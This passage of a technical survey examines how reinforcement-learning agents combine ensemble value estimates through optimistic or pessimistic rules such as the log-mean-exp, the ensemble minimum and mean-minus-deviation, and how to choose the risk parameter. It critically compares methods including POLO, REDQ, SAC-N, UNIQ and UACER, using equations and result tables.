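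K-learning and ERSAC use the same τ everywhere, so uncertainty in one part of the environment affects how randomly the agent acts in another. For bandits, O'Donoghue and Lattimore show that K-learning is a special case of their method in which all arms must have the same temperature. With separate temperatures and Gaussian beliefs, each arm's bonus becomes

σ_a √(−2 log π(a))

where π(a) is the probability of choosing the arm, so arms that the agent seldom chooses get a larger bonus. If A and B have Gaussian beliefs with their usual means and variances, the best single temperature gives a bound of 12.71 and selects B 64% of the time. Separate temperatures give a bound of 12.01 and select B about half the time. The expected value of the better arm is 11.03, so separate temperatures remove a good deal of the excess optimism.

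*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) extends this to problems with many steps. Its method, VAPOR, approximates the posterior probability that the best policy visits each state and takes each action. VAPOR's regret bound is of the same order as K-learning's, and K-learning is approximately the special case with equal temperatures. On DeepSea, VAPOR learned faster than both K-learning and Thompson sampling as the grid grew. Its drawback is that it requires solving a convex optimisation problem that grows with the number of states, actions and steps.

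A simpler version for neural networks, VAPOR-lite, sets each temperature to the standard deviation of the reward predictions. On Atari, it reached an ordinary actor-critic's peak median score in about half as many frames. It also beat an agent trained on ERSAC's objective. Tarbouriech and colleagues attribute this second result to the separate temperatures, but the two agents also had different bonuses (σ for VAPOR-lite and σ²/(2τ) for the other), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the temperatures.

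More recent work on related problems still leaves the risk parameter to the designer. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explores with an upper confidence bound on reward and a lower one on cost. The widths of both bounds are fixed, and the paper suggests adjusting them during learning as future work. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) applies the entropic risk measure to random returns rather than to lack of knowledge. It stabilises training by not computing the exponential value function explicitly and by normalising and clipping the updates, but warns that this may not be enough in every setting and that β needs tuning for each task. K-learning's way of choosing τ doesn't transfer directly to that problem, because it minimises regret for an agent whose ultimate objective is the highest expected reward, whereas β is part of the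 objective for an agent that is sensitive to risk in its returns.

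## Neural-network ensembles: optimistic planning and pessimistic targets

K-learning has a regret guarantee, but it needs exact beliefs about the environment. With neural networks, designers usually combine an ensemble of value estimates by a simpler rule and test whether it works. Whether the rule should be optimistic or pessimistic when the estimates disagree depends on how the agent uses the combined value. A planner can visit a state with an uncertain value and find out whether it is good, so optimism helps it explore. An agent that trains on its own estimates spreads any overestimate to earlier states, so most methods that train this way are pessimistic.

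### Optimism at the end of a plan

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* applies the exponential formula to value networks in a method called POLO. The agent, typically a simulated robot, has an accurate model of its environment but can't plan far enough ahead to see all the consequences of an action. It plans H steps and relies on the ensemble for everything after that:

score of a plan = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_{H−1} + γ^H V̂(s_H)

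V̂(s) = log Σ_k exp(κV_k(s))

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Simulate many variations of the current plan, score each one and average them, giving more weight to those with higher scores.
2. Take the first action of the resulting plan, store the state and plan again from the next one.
3. At regular intervals, draw a batch of stored states. For each state and each network k, find the N-step plan with the highest total of rewards plus γ^N V_k at its last state.
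4. Train network k to predict these totals, using a randomised prior function to keep the networks diverse.

Step 3 uses each network's own estimate V_k rather than the combined V̂, so optimism affects where the agent goes but not the values it learns.

Planning many steps ahead also reduces the effect of errors in the value estimates. If V̂ is wrong by at most ε in every state, an agent that plans H steps ahead loses at most 2γ^H ε/(1 − γ^H) compared with the best policy. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 198ε for one step and 2.2ε for 64 steps. An optimistic premium counts as an error in this bound, so planning further ahead makes a badly chosen κ less harmful.

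### The missing division by κ

The printed formula equals κ × LME_κ + log K. For plans of equal length only the factor κ matters, and choosing the plan with the highest score is the same as maximising

(1/κ)(r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_{H−1}) + γ^H LME_κ(s_H)

so κ also determines how much the rewards along the way count. Suppose one plan collects 3 and ends in a state that every network values at 10, while another collects nothing and ends in a state that every network values at 15. Ignoring discounting, the second plan is better, by 15 to 13. With the printed formula at κ = 0.5, and leaving out the offset, the first scores 3 + 5 = 8 and the second 7.5, so the agent picks the worse plan. The networks agree completely here, so the mistake has nothing to do with optimism. With κ above 1, the agent makes the opposite mistake and undervalues rewards along the way.

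As κ approaches zero, the printed formula approaches log K in every state, so the learned values no longer influence the plan. The POLO paper doesn't report the κ it used, and its code may have differed from the printed formula, so we don't know how much, if at all, this distorted its experiments. The normalised version in *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* avoids the problem.

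### What the POLO experiments compare

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* tests exploration by putting a point mass in two flat worlds without rewards, an empty box and a maze, and measuring how much of each the agent covers, averaged over 10 random seeds. POLO with 32-step plans covered more than an agent that moved at random. It also covered more than an agent that used the same kind of ensemble but looked only one step ahead, which could make little use of uncertainty about a distant corridor because it couldn't plan a route there.

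In the hardest test, a simulated humanoid has to stand up from lying on its back. Reward increases with the height of its body, so sitting up earns more reward quickly, and a planner with a short horizon gets stuck in that position. POLO used six networks, each with two layers of 16 units, and simulated 120 plans of 64 steps for each action. It learned to stand up consistently within 12,000 steps, or 96 seconds of experience, using 24 CPU core hours. The paper cites a model-free method that took about five days of experience and 128 core hours.

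That is 4,500 times less experience but only about five times less computation. The 96 seconds exclude everything the agent simulates while planning. It simulates 120 plans of 64 steps for each of 12,000 actions, which comes to 92 million steps, or about 8.5 days of simulated time, not counting the plans that produce the training targets.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the combining rule. Ordinary planning, the baseline for the humanoid, has no learned values, and the one-step agent has a different horizon. To measure what the log-sum-exp contributes, the experiment would need an agent that takes the mean of the same six networks, or follows one of them.

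*Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* compares POLO with a planner that has the same computing budget but no value networks. It reports average reward per step over five seeds, in tasks without resets.

| Task | POLO | Planning alone |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, hidden changes of target speed | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| Humanoid, hidden changes of arm weight | 1.85 | 1.86 |
| Four-legged robot, joints that fail | 4.29 | 4.32 |
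| Maze with sparse rewards, new goals | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Maze with sparse rewards, changing walls | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The value networks helped greatly with the hopper, which falls over if planning covers only the near future, but they made little difference in the mazes, where exploration should matter most. This suggests that POLO benefits more from having long-range estimates than from making those estimates optimistic.

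The same paper uses the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions to decide how far ahead to plan, but finds that the standard deviation doesn't rise when the environment changes without warning. The networks still make similar predictions because they all learned from the same outdated experience. The paper therefore adds a second signal that does rise, the gap between the predicted value and the value the planner finds.

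### Training a more reliable ensemble

Later planners were also optimistic but used a different formula. *Learning to Plan Optimistically* (2020) uses learned models to predict future states and an upper confidence bound on value to guide data collection. Making the multiplier on the bound's uncertainty term negative gives a cautious objective.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues investigate why exploration with value ensembles remains unreliable. One problem is the randomised prior function, which POLO also uses. In a one-step Bellman update, adding the fixed random network g to a member means that its trainable network in effect learns from the altered reward

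r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

The difference between the two g terms is noise, and later updates spread it through the value estimates. The DEVOTE method uses one network to learn the expected value from the real rewards, another to learn to cancel g wherever there are data, and a third to carry what remains of g back to earlier states as an exploration bonus.

DEVOTE also has two policies. One maximises the mean plus the bonus and collects all the data. The other maximises the mean alone, and the targets for the expected value use only its actions. So DEVOTE, like POLO, keeps optimism out of the learned values.

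The bonus also keeps changing as the agent explores, and networks gradually lose their ability to adapt. In a U-shaped maze, more and more neurons became inactive and exploration stalled. Regularly mixing fresh random weights into the bonus network and the exploring policy prevented this. DEVOTE reached more new states and earned higher returns than the other exploration methods in the comparison. Its combining rule is an ordinary linear bonus, so the improvement came from how the networks learn, not how they are combined.

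### Why maximising over noisy estimates overestimates

An agent without a planner usually trains on the target r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′). Even if the error in every Q-value averages zero, the maximum tends to pick an action with a positive error. Suppose A actions are equally good and have independent errors spread evenly between −τ and τ (here τ is an error size, not a temperature). The expected maximum is then too high by

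τ(A − 1)/(A + 1)

or 0.6τ for four actions. If this happens at every step with γ = 0.9, the overestimate can grow to 0.9 × 0.6τ/(1 − 0.9) = 5.4τ.

Averaging the members before taking the maximum reduces the bias. *Reducing Variance in Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Ensemble of Deep Networks* (2022) does this in a method called MeanQ. With five independent members, the initial bias of 0.6τ falls to about 0.27τ. But averaging can't remove the bias completely, as *Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning* (Wang, Lin and Zhang, 2023) points out.

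A minimum can. Maxmin Q-learning takes the lowest estimate of each action across its ensemble, then the maximum over actions. REDQ does the same with a randomly chosen subset of the ensemble. Under the same assumptions about the errors, the bias with M members in the minimum is

τ(1 − 2f), where f = [1/(1 + 1/M)] × [2/(2 + 1/M)] × … × [A/(A + 1/M)]

For four actions this gives the following values.

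| Members in the minimum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, in units of τ | 0.60 | 0.19 | −0.07 | −0.35 | −0.63 |

A third member turns the overestimate into a slight underestimate. With only two actions, two members are enough. In practice some members are less accurate than others, and their errors change during training, so the best number of members changes too. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, three members work best when the errors are small and four when they are large.

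AdaEQ runs the current policy, compares the value estimates with the returns the policy achieves, and adjusts how many ensemble members it takes the minimum over to keep the bias near zero. On simulated robots it achieved higher returns than REDQ and than averaging. However, the agent needs test runs, which aren't available in offline learning.

*Aggressive Q-Learning with Ensembles* (2021) offers finer control by averaging the lowest K of N estimates. It proves that the expected bias never falls as K increases with N fixed, and never rises as N increases with K fixed. For action B, the three lowest of the five estimates average 6.67, which is the conditional value at risk at α = 60%.

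### Ensemble size as a hidden risk parameter

SAC-N, an offline method from 2021, uses the minimum of N networks' value estimates in both the training target and the policy update. How pessimistic its value estimates are therefore depends on N.

For K independent Gaussian estimates, the expected minimum is μ − c(K)σ. The log-mean-exp of the full Gaussian belief is μ − |β|σ²/2 for negative β, so the two are equal when |β| = 2c(K)/σ.

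| Members K | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c(K) | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 3.04 |
| Equivalent \|β\|σ | 1.13 | 2.33 | 3.08 | 4.50 | 6.07 |

Going from 5 to 50 members nearly doubles the equivalent risk aversion. The equivalent β also depends on the amount of data, through σ. For a five-member minimum, β is about −1.2 when σ = 2 and −12 when σ = 0.2.

REDQ's pessimism depends on the size of the random subset, not on the number of networks it trains. The table applies several cautious rules to actions A and B.

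| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of all five | 9 | 4 |
| Minimum of two random members, on average | 9.60 | 6.50 |
| Average of the three lowest | 9.67 | 6.67 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 9.37 | 5.37 |
| Log-mean-exp, β = −0.5 | 9.90 | 6.61 |

Three of the rules give B nearly the same value, but the log-mean-exp treats A differently. It deducts 24 times as much from B as from A, while the other rules deduct five to seven times as much. A designer who regards small disagreements as harmless noise might prefer the log-mean-exp. If small disagreements often hide larger errors, as they can when the networks share their training data, the other rules are safer.

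The size of a pessimistic ensemble also matters in language-model training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, a method that trains several copies of a model on separate parts of a set of human preferences. PEPO scores a response by the lowest probability that any copy gives it, after a correction that makes the copies comparable. The paper proves that the best ensemble is the smallest one that guarantees pessimism. Each extra copy makes the minimum more cautious and leaves less data for the others.

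PEPO generates a response from one copy and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others. If two copies agree, PEPO accepts every response. If one copy gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other reverses them, PEPO accepts one response in five, ignoring the correction. Responses therefore take longer to generate when the copies disagree. Barla and colleagues report better results than standard preference training on four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

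### Uncertainty sets over Q-values

Taking the minimum separately for each action can be too pessimistic about a policy that mixes actions. The earlier actions C and D each have a lowest estimate of 0, so a coin flip between them also scores 0, although both ensemble members estimate its value at 5.

Chenreddy and Delage address this in Epistemic Robust Soft Actor-Critic, the other method called ERSAC. The method builds a set of plausible Q-values for all actions together and scores a policy by its worst average value within the set. They compare three shapes:

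- A box allows each action its lowest estimate independently of the others. This is SAC-N, and the coin flip scores 0.
- The convex hull contains only the members' own estimates and weighted averages of them. The score is the policy's value according to its least favourable member, which is 5 for the coin flip.
- An ellipsoid uses the members' mean and covariance. Working out the worst case gives the policy's mean value minus a multiple of its standard deviation across members. The members agree about the coin flip, so this is also 5.

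The ellipsoid is therefore a mean-minus-deviation rule for whole policies.

To test the shapes, Chenreddy and Delage generated datasets of different sizes from cautious, neutral and bold behaviour. The scores below are averages over the three kinds of behaviour, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a good reference policy scores 100.

| Task and data | Box (SAC-N) | Convex hull | Ellipsoid around 90% of members |
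|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 10 transitions per state | 47 | 58 | 60 |
| RiverSwim, 1,000 per state | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| CartPole, 1,000 transitions | 76 | 74 | 79 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 transitions | 69 | 74 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 transitions | 98 | 100 | 104 |

The shape of the set matters mainly when data are scarce. The box and the convex hull both take a minimum over an ensemble, so the difference in their scores mostly reflects whether the rule treats actions jointly. Treating them jointly raised the score by 11 points in RiverSwim and 5 in LunarLander with the smallest datasets, but lowered it by 2 in CartPole. The ellipsoid also changes how cautious the agent is, so its much larger gain in LunarLander may not come from its shape alone. Enlarging the ellipsoid to cover all ensemble members instead of 90% lowered the RiverSwim score from 60 to 55.

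A version that needs less computation replaces the ensemble with one network that takes a random input and produces Gaussian uncertainty. It scored 97 on the small LunarLander dataset, the same as the ensemble. Its ellipsoid contains the Q-values of all actions at once with a chosen probability, so its penalty grows with the number of actions. For 90%, the penalty is 2.15 standard deviations with two actions and 2.79 with four. The number of actions therefore implicitly affects the level of risk aversion, much as the ensemble size does for the minimum.

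### Caution that varies with the state

*UNIQ* builds on IQL, an offline method that learns values without evaluating actions outside the dataset. IQL's expectile setting determines how strongly the values lean towards the better outcomes in the data. UNIQ lowers the expectile in states where an ensemble of value networks disagrees, which makes its value estimates more cautious there.

A standard deviation of 0.5 may be large in one task and small in another, so UNIQ divides the standard deviation by a typical prediction error on data held back from training. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves this ratio unchanged. UNIQ also trains its Q-values on the ensemble mean minus λ standard deviations. The table compares scores on standard datasets of simulated robot movement, where 100 is expert level. The averages cover nine datasets, and the memory figures are mostly estimates.

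| Method | Average score | Hopper, medium-quality data | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 81.6 | 67.5 | 530 |
| SAC-N | 83.5 | 40.8 | 700 |
| UNIQ | 85.2 | 75.6 | 250 |
| ReBRAC | 89.7 | 102.3 | 1,200 |
| EDAC | 92.9 | 101.7 | 2,500 |

EDAC is SAC-N with an extra training term that makes the networks respond differently to changes in the action. Both methods take the minimum over the ensemble, but EDAC scores more than twice as high on the hopper data. This suggests that making the ensemble more diverse can matter more than the choice of combining rule, although the two methods may have used different numbers of networks.

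The evidence for UNIQ's penalty is weaker. The paper argues that no single λ suits every task, but in a test on four datasets, λ = 0 scored higher than λ = 1 on both a walking task (82.5 against 77.4) and a hopper task (58.1 against 13.7). Choosing λ separately for each dataset raised the average only from 57.7 to 59.4, and the test used one random seed. UNIQ also scored 59.3 on that hopper dataset in this test but 101.6 in the main results, which average three seeds, so differences of a few points mean little.

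### Optimism from a quantile

*Quantile of Means* (Cassel and Rosenberg, 2026) provides an optimistic counterpart to pessimistic minima, with a strong guarantee. Its agent minimises losses, so a low estimate is the optimistic one. The agent assigns its observations of each action to B separate datasets in turn, estimates the total future loss from each dataset, and uses a low quantile of the B estimates.

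Each dataset's estimate divides the sum of its n observations by n + 1 instead of n, which makes it slightly too low. By an inequality for non-negative random variables, the estimate then lies below the true mean with probability at least 1/13, whatever the distribution. The agent takes the estimate 1/65 of the way up the sorted list, which is optimistic with high probability if B is large enough. This method needs no bonus or visit count.

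Unlike the minimum, a quantile doesn't become more extreme as the ensemble grows. If the ensemble size B doubles, the quantile's position in the sorted list doubles too, and the estimate becomes more stable. Cassel and Rosenberg prove that worst-case regret grows in proportion to √(H³SAK), ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with K. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and K the number of episodes. No algorithm can improve on this rate.

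The required ensemble is far larger than any in deep reinforcement learning. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, 10,000 episodes and a 5% chance of failure, B is 515 and the agent uses the eighth-lowest estimate. It has to try an action 515 times in the same state and at the same step before every dataset contains one observation of it. The constants in the bound's extra term are also so large that, for this problem, the bound falls below the greatest possible regret only after several trillion episodes. The result shows that an ensemble alone can drive efficient exploration, but not that ten networks are enough. With ten members, the same rule picks the most optimistic estimate.

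### Changing the attitude during training

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, train a robot controller against an adversary that pushes the robot to make it fail. Both use an ensemble of five value networks and combine them as

mean + λ_n × standard deviation, with λ_n = 0.85 exp(−3n/N) + 0.15

where n is the current training round and N = 200 is the total. The multiplier starts at 1 and ends at 0.19, so the rule is always optimistic, but less so over time. Using the K − 1 version of the standard deviation, as they do, B scores 13.06 and A 10.71 at the start. By the end B scores 9.78 and A 10.14, and A overtakes B after about 117 rounds.

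Unlike POLO and DEVOTE, this method puts the optimistic value into the training targets, which could make overestimation worse. Wu and colleagues argue that the adversary already makes learning hard, and that pessimism would lead the controller to reject good actions as well. They tested the final controllers against a new adversary trained to defeat them. Averaged over five seeds, their controller scored 335 on a sparse-reward balancing task, compared with 111 for the best earlier method. The corresponding scores were 97 and 15 on a hopping task, and 313 and 293 on a running task.

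Their convergence proof is less convincing because it treats the average of the networks as equal to the true value, on the grounds that each network is unbiased. The average of five unbiased estimates still has an error, and networks that train on their own optimistic estimates are unlikely to be unbiased.

They also compared combining rules directly. With the rest of the method unchanged, the optimistic rule beat the minimum on all four tasks, as well as two rules that subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, one with a growing multiplier and one with a shrinking multiplier. On the hopping task, a shrinking bonus also beat the plain mean and a constant bonus. These are the most direct comparisons of combining rules among the methods here, but they apply to training against an adversary, and none includes the log-mean-exp.

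No published experiment appears to compare the log-mean-exp with the minimum or a mean-deviation rule on the same ensemble of value networks. A fair test would need to match the average size of the rules' premiums, because otherwise a difference in caution could be mistaken for an advantage of the formula. It would also need to vary the amount of data, because rules that give equal premiums at the start of training give different ones as the networks' estimates become more similar.

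## Estimating the quantity from few members and choosing the risk parameter

The log-mean-exp of a small ensemble tends to give too small a premium, by an amount that depends on β, the number of members and how independent they are. This makes it difficult to match the premiums of two combining rules.

### Why a small ensemble gives too small a premium

Suppose the K members are independent draws from the agent's belief distribution over a value V. The agent wants (1/β) log E[exp(βV)], but it can only estimate the expectation by averaging the exponentials over its members. That average is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low in expectation, by Jensen's inequality, because the logarithm is concave. The combined value is therefore too low on average when β > 0 and too high when β < 0, because dividing by a negative number reverses the error. In both cases it is too close to the mean on average,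 so an optimistic agent explores too little and a pessimistic agent is not cautious enough. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) makes the same point about insurers, who underestimate their entropic risk when they calculate it from past losses.

To find the size of the error, let R = exp(βV), let M be its true mean, and let R̄ be the average over the K members. Expanding the logarithm around M gives

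log R̄ ≈ log M + (R̄ − M)/M − (R̄ − M)²/(2M²)

The second term averages zero, and the third averages −Var(R)/(2KM²). Nowozin, in *Debiasing Evidence Approximations*, shows that the bias of such a logarithm is of order 1/K. Domke and Sheldon (2018), in *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference*, prove that K times the bias approaches Var(R)/(2M²) as K grows, under mild conditions. For a Gaussian belief Var(R)/M² is exp(β²σ²) − 1, so after dividing by β the shortfall is about

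(exp(β²σ²) − 1)/(2Kβ)

With K = 5 and βσ = 1, the formula gives a loss of 0.17σ out of a true premium of 0.5σ. The formula is a large-K approximation, and numerical integration gives a loss closer to 0.14σ. Even when β is close to zero, an estimate from five members loses a fifth of the premium on average, because the expected variance of K draws around their own average is only (K − 1)/K of the true variance.

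The approximation fails for larger β. Above βσ ≈ 1.63, it implies that five members lose more than the whole premium, which is impossible because the log-mean-exp for β > 0 is never below the members' average. The log-mean-exp also never exceeds the highest estimate, which gives a firmer limit. The maximum of five Gaussian draws is on average 1.163σ above the mean, and the true premium is larger than this once βσ exceeds about 2.33. Raising β further changes the five-member result very little.

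Estimation is harder when beliefs are skewed. In an example from Sadana and colleagues, an insurer faces losses from a gamma distribution with mean 2.4 and standard deviation 0.76. The correct price is 2.74 at a risk aversion of 1 and 3.27 at a risk aversion of 2. They drew 10,000 datasets of each size and found that the more risk-averse insurers underpriced significantly even with 500 past losses. This is because the ratio Var(R)/M² rises from 1.9 at a risk aversion of 1 to about 200 million at 2, compared with 9 at a risk aversion of 2 for a Gaussian with the same standard deviation.

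### Correcting the bias

One remedy is the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the old one, measures how far their estimates fall short, and adds the difference back. Sadana and colleagues found that this corrects too little, since resampling cannot produce an extreme loss that isn't in the data. They instead draw the new datasets from a mixture of Gaussians fitted to represent the tail well, but five value estimates are too few to fit a tail.

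The jackknife needs no fitted distribution. *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018) gives the first-order version, which is Nowozin's. Applied to an ensemble, it is

K × LME(all K members) − (K − 1) × average LME with one member left out

At β = 0.5 this raises action A from 10.10 to 10.13 and action B from 12.07 to 13.72. It also increases the variance, because the result depends even more on the extreme member. At β = 1 it gives B a value of 16.24, which is above B's highest estimate of 15.

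A designer who trusts the Gaussian assumption can use the mean plus β/2 times the sample variance, computed with divisor K − 1. This estimator is unbiased for Gaussian draws and gives B a value of 13.13 at β = 0.5. However, it can exceed the highest estimate in the ensemble, and it can violate dominance, which the log-mean-exp does not.

### The effective number of members

The softmax weights show how many members the result really depends on. A common summary is

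K_eff = 1/Σ_k w_k²

which equals K when the weights are equal and 1 when one member has all the weight.

| β | K_eff for A | K_eff for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 4.98 | 4.35 |
| 0.5 | 4.54 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 3.52 | 1.02 |

At β = 1, the estimate of 15 has 99% of B's weight, so the agent trains five members but in effect uses only one to value B. In a very large ensemble with Gaussian estimates, the effective share of members is exp(−β²σ²), which is 37% at βσ = 1 and 2% at βσ = 2.

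The same number gives an estimate of the bias. Replacing Var(R)/M² by its value in the ensemble turns the shortfall into

(1/K_eff − 1/K)/(2β)

For B at β = 1 this is 0.39, but it could not have exceeded 0.40, the value when one member has all the weight. If the true belief were Gaussian with B's mean and variance, the premium would be 6.6, whereas the five estimates give 4.40. A low K_eff is therefore a useful warning, but the designer can't use it to work out how much of the premium is missing.

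### Members that share errors

These calculations assume independent draws. Networks that train on the same data with the same method tend to make the same mistakes. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which combines several language models when they generate answers, derives the effect on accuracy: if any two experts have correlation η, then m of them are worth

m/(1 + η(m − 1))

independent ones. At η = 0.5, five count as 1.67, a hundred count as 1.98, and no number counts as more than 2.

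Correlated errors also shrink the risk premium. Each member's error is the sum of a part shared by all members, with variance ρσ², and an individual part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Only the individual part makes the members disagree. With Gaussian errors and many members, the premium is therefore β(1 − ρ)σ²/2 instead of βσ²/2, and adding members does not close the gap. At ρ = 0.9 the premium is a tenth of what it should be, while a standard-deviation bonus would keep about a third of its correct size.

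Some evidence suggests that value networks converge on each other. In *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, Sheikh and Bölöni (2020) first trained two networks of different sizes to fit a sine wave, using different starting weights, batch sizes and learning rates. By their similarity measure, the outputs went from 0% to 98% similar. They then trained a two-network Maxmin agent on a simple catching game. The return was relatively high after 500 and 2,000 episodes, when the networks' internal representations differed, and lowest after 1,000 and 3,000 episodes, when they were most alike. This result comes from only one agent, and the changes in return could have caused the changes in similarity rather than the reverse.

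Sheikh and Bölöni's remedy rewards the networks for having weights of unequal size, which they measure with indices that economists use for income inequality. The best version at least doubled the return on one game and raised it by at least 50% on another. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they picked the best of five indices and four strengths for each game. Networks with weights of different sizes can also make identical predictions, so this kind of diversity doesn't guarantee useful disagreement.

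*Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025) notes that members become less diverse as networks get larger, and that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates generally get worse as its members predict better. A designer who switches to larger networks may therefore lose some of the premium even if β stays the same. Forcing members apart also has drawbacks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that diversity always reduces an ensemble's loss if bias and variance stay fixed, but methods for increasing diversity often change both.

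### Disagreement on the wrong scale

An ensemble can rank its uncertainties correctly and still get their size wrong. If the members' spread is half what it should be everywhere, a variance premium falls to a quarter of its correct value. With Gaussian estimates, multiplying β by four would fix this. No single β can fix an ensemble that is overconfident in only some states.

Large errors of scale do occur. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tests learned models of a robot's movement and finds that they underestimate noise by one to four orders of magnitude. The original method discards this noise, which is aleatoric uncertainty in a model of the next state, so the figure doesn't carry over to value ensembles. The ranking by epistemic uncertainty was also doubtful one step ahead. The correlation was positive in 23 of 45 dimensions, which is about what chance would give, though the test used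 only four independent trajectories.

The way a designer creates disagreement in a value ensemble matters. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that priors defined by random network weights gave poorly calibrated uncertainty in regression, because nobody knows what distribution over functions those weights imply. Priors that specify the random functions directly did better.

### Choosing β

The shape of the rule depends on βσ, so it is easier to choose that product first. If b is the chosen value and s is the ensemble's typical standard deviation over the states the agent visits, then β = b/s. With b = 0.1, the premium in a typical state is a twentieth of a standard deviation, and the agent might as well use the mean. With b = 1, it is half a standard deviation, minus the bias. Above b = 2.33, the premium estimated from five members cannot, on average, reach the value given by the formula. Dividing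 all values by s and using β = b has the same effect.

The agent should use the same scale s for all the actions it compares, because a separate β = b/σ for each action would turn the rule into a standard-deviation bonus. The ensemble's spread is also a poor basis for s if the ensemble is overconfident. *UNIQ* uses prediction errors on held-out data instead, and these could also set s for the log-mean-exp.

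Annealing changes β on a schedule. Wu and colleagues shrink a standard-deviation bonus during training so that their agent explores early and less later. With a log-mean-exp, the premium already shrinks as σ² falls, even if β is fixed. If β and σ both halve, the premium falls to an eighth of its original value, so a designer who copies a decaying schedule from a standard-deviation method may end exploration much earlier than intended. K-learning's temperature rule instead raises β as the agent learns.

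The third approach is to adjust β from observed errors, as Wang and colleagues do for the number of members in AdaEQ's minimum. Their tolerance parameter lets the designer favour over- or underestimation. A similar loop could lower β when the combined values exceed the returns of test runs and raise it when they fall short. This makes sense for training targets, which should be accurate, but would be a mistake for exploration, where the combined value is supposed to exceed the expected return and removing that gap would remove the optimism. Test runs also provide no evidence about actions that the current policy never takes.

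### When the scale or the horizon changes

Changing the discount factor changes the scale of values, just as changing the rewards does. Suppose the agent is unsure of a constant part of the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step. The standard deviation of the value is then 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. If β stays at 0.5, βσ rises from 0.5 to 5 and the true premium rises from 0.25 to 25, but the premium estimated from five members can be at most 11.6 on average. The agent is mildly optimistic at γ = 0.9, and at γ = 0.99 it in effect uses the maximum of the members' values.

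Dividing β by ten would restore the earlier attitude to risk here. But if the uncertainties at different steps are independent, the standard deviation of the value is 0.1/√(1 − γ²), which rises only from 0.23 to 0.71, so β should fall by a factor of about three. The right adjustment depends on how errors are correlated over time, so measuring the ensemble's spread again is safer than applying a formula.

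A β that is too small for the reward scale is easier to miss than one that is too large. If σ = 1 and β = 0.5, dividing all rewards by 100 reduces βσ to 0.005. The agent then effectively ignores disagreement, but it still trains normally and without any error. Software that rescales rewards by a running average causes a similar problem, because the same β then produces a different degree of risk sensitivity as training proceeds.

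### Learning the certainty equivalent by gradient descent

An agent with K estimates can compute their log-mean-exp directly. An agent that is sensitive to risk in its returns has a harder task, because its network must learn the log-mean-exp of a random target y, the reward plus the next state's value, from one sample at a time. Ordinary squared error teaches the network the plain mean instead. Applying the log-mean-exp to each sample first doesn't help, because with K = 1 the formula returns the sample itself and the whole premium is lost.

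The usual solution is to apply squared error to the exponentials:

(exp(βV) − exp(βy))²/(2β²)

The correct V minimises the average of this loss, but *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* shows why the loss trains badly. For small errors, it is approximately exp(2βV) times the ordinary squared error, so adding a constant to every value rescales the loss, though it shouldn't affect learning. At β = −1, raising all values by 5 divides the loss by about 22,000, which nearly stops learning, and lowering them by 5 multiplies it by the same factor, which makes the gradients explode.

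The paper recommends a loss based on the Itakura–Saito distance from audio processing, which earlier work on hedging had already used. In the notation here it is

L = [exp(β(y − V)) − β(y − V) − 1]/β²

and its derivative with respect to V is

[1 − exp(β(y − V))]/β

The average derivative is zero when exp(βV) = E[exp(βy)], so V is exactly the log-mean-exp of y. The loss depends only on the difference between V and y, and for small errors it is close to half the squared error. At β = −1, a prediction that is 2 too high costs 4.39 and one that is 2 too low costs 1.14, as suits a cautious agent. (The paper's caption to its graph of the losses has these two cases the wrong way round.)

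The experiments compared it with the exponential squared error and with a "softplus" loss, which gives the correct value only if the target is Gaussian.

- In a stock-trading problem with Gaussian returns, all three losses did equally well. With a quadratic payoff at the end, the softplus loss led to the wrong value function.
- In hedging an option at β = −10, all five runs with the exponential squared error failed. The other two losses converged, and the Itakura–Saito loss varied less between runs when risk aversion was high.
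- In a warehouse task on a 5 × 5 grid at β = −0.1, the exponential squared error destabilised training, and the other two losses performed about equally over three runs.

The setting β = −10 is less extreme than it looks, because the stock price in that problem moves with a standard deviation of 0.2 over the whole task, which makes |β|σ about 2 for one share.

The new loss removes the dependence on the level of the values, but the gradients are still noisy. At the correct V, the term exp(β(y − V)) averages 1, and for a Gaussian target its variance is exp(β²σ²) − 1. This quantity also sets the bias of a small ensemble. At |β|σ = 2, the term's standard deviation is about seven times its mean. The hedging experiments also clipped large gradients. Clipping prevents overflow, but it weakens the influence of the rare bad outcomes that a risk-averse agent most needs to learn about.

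### How much data risk-sensitive learning needs

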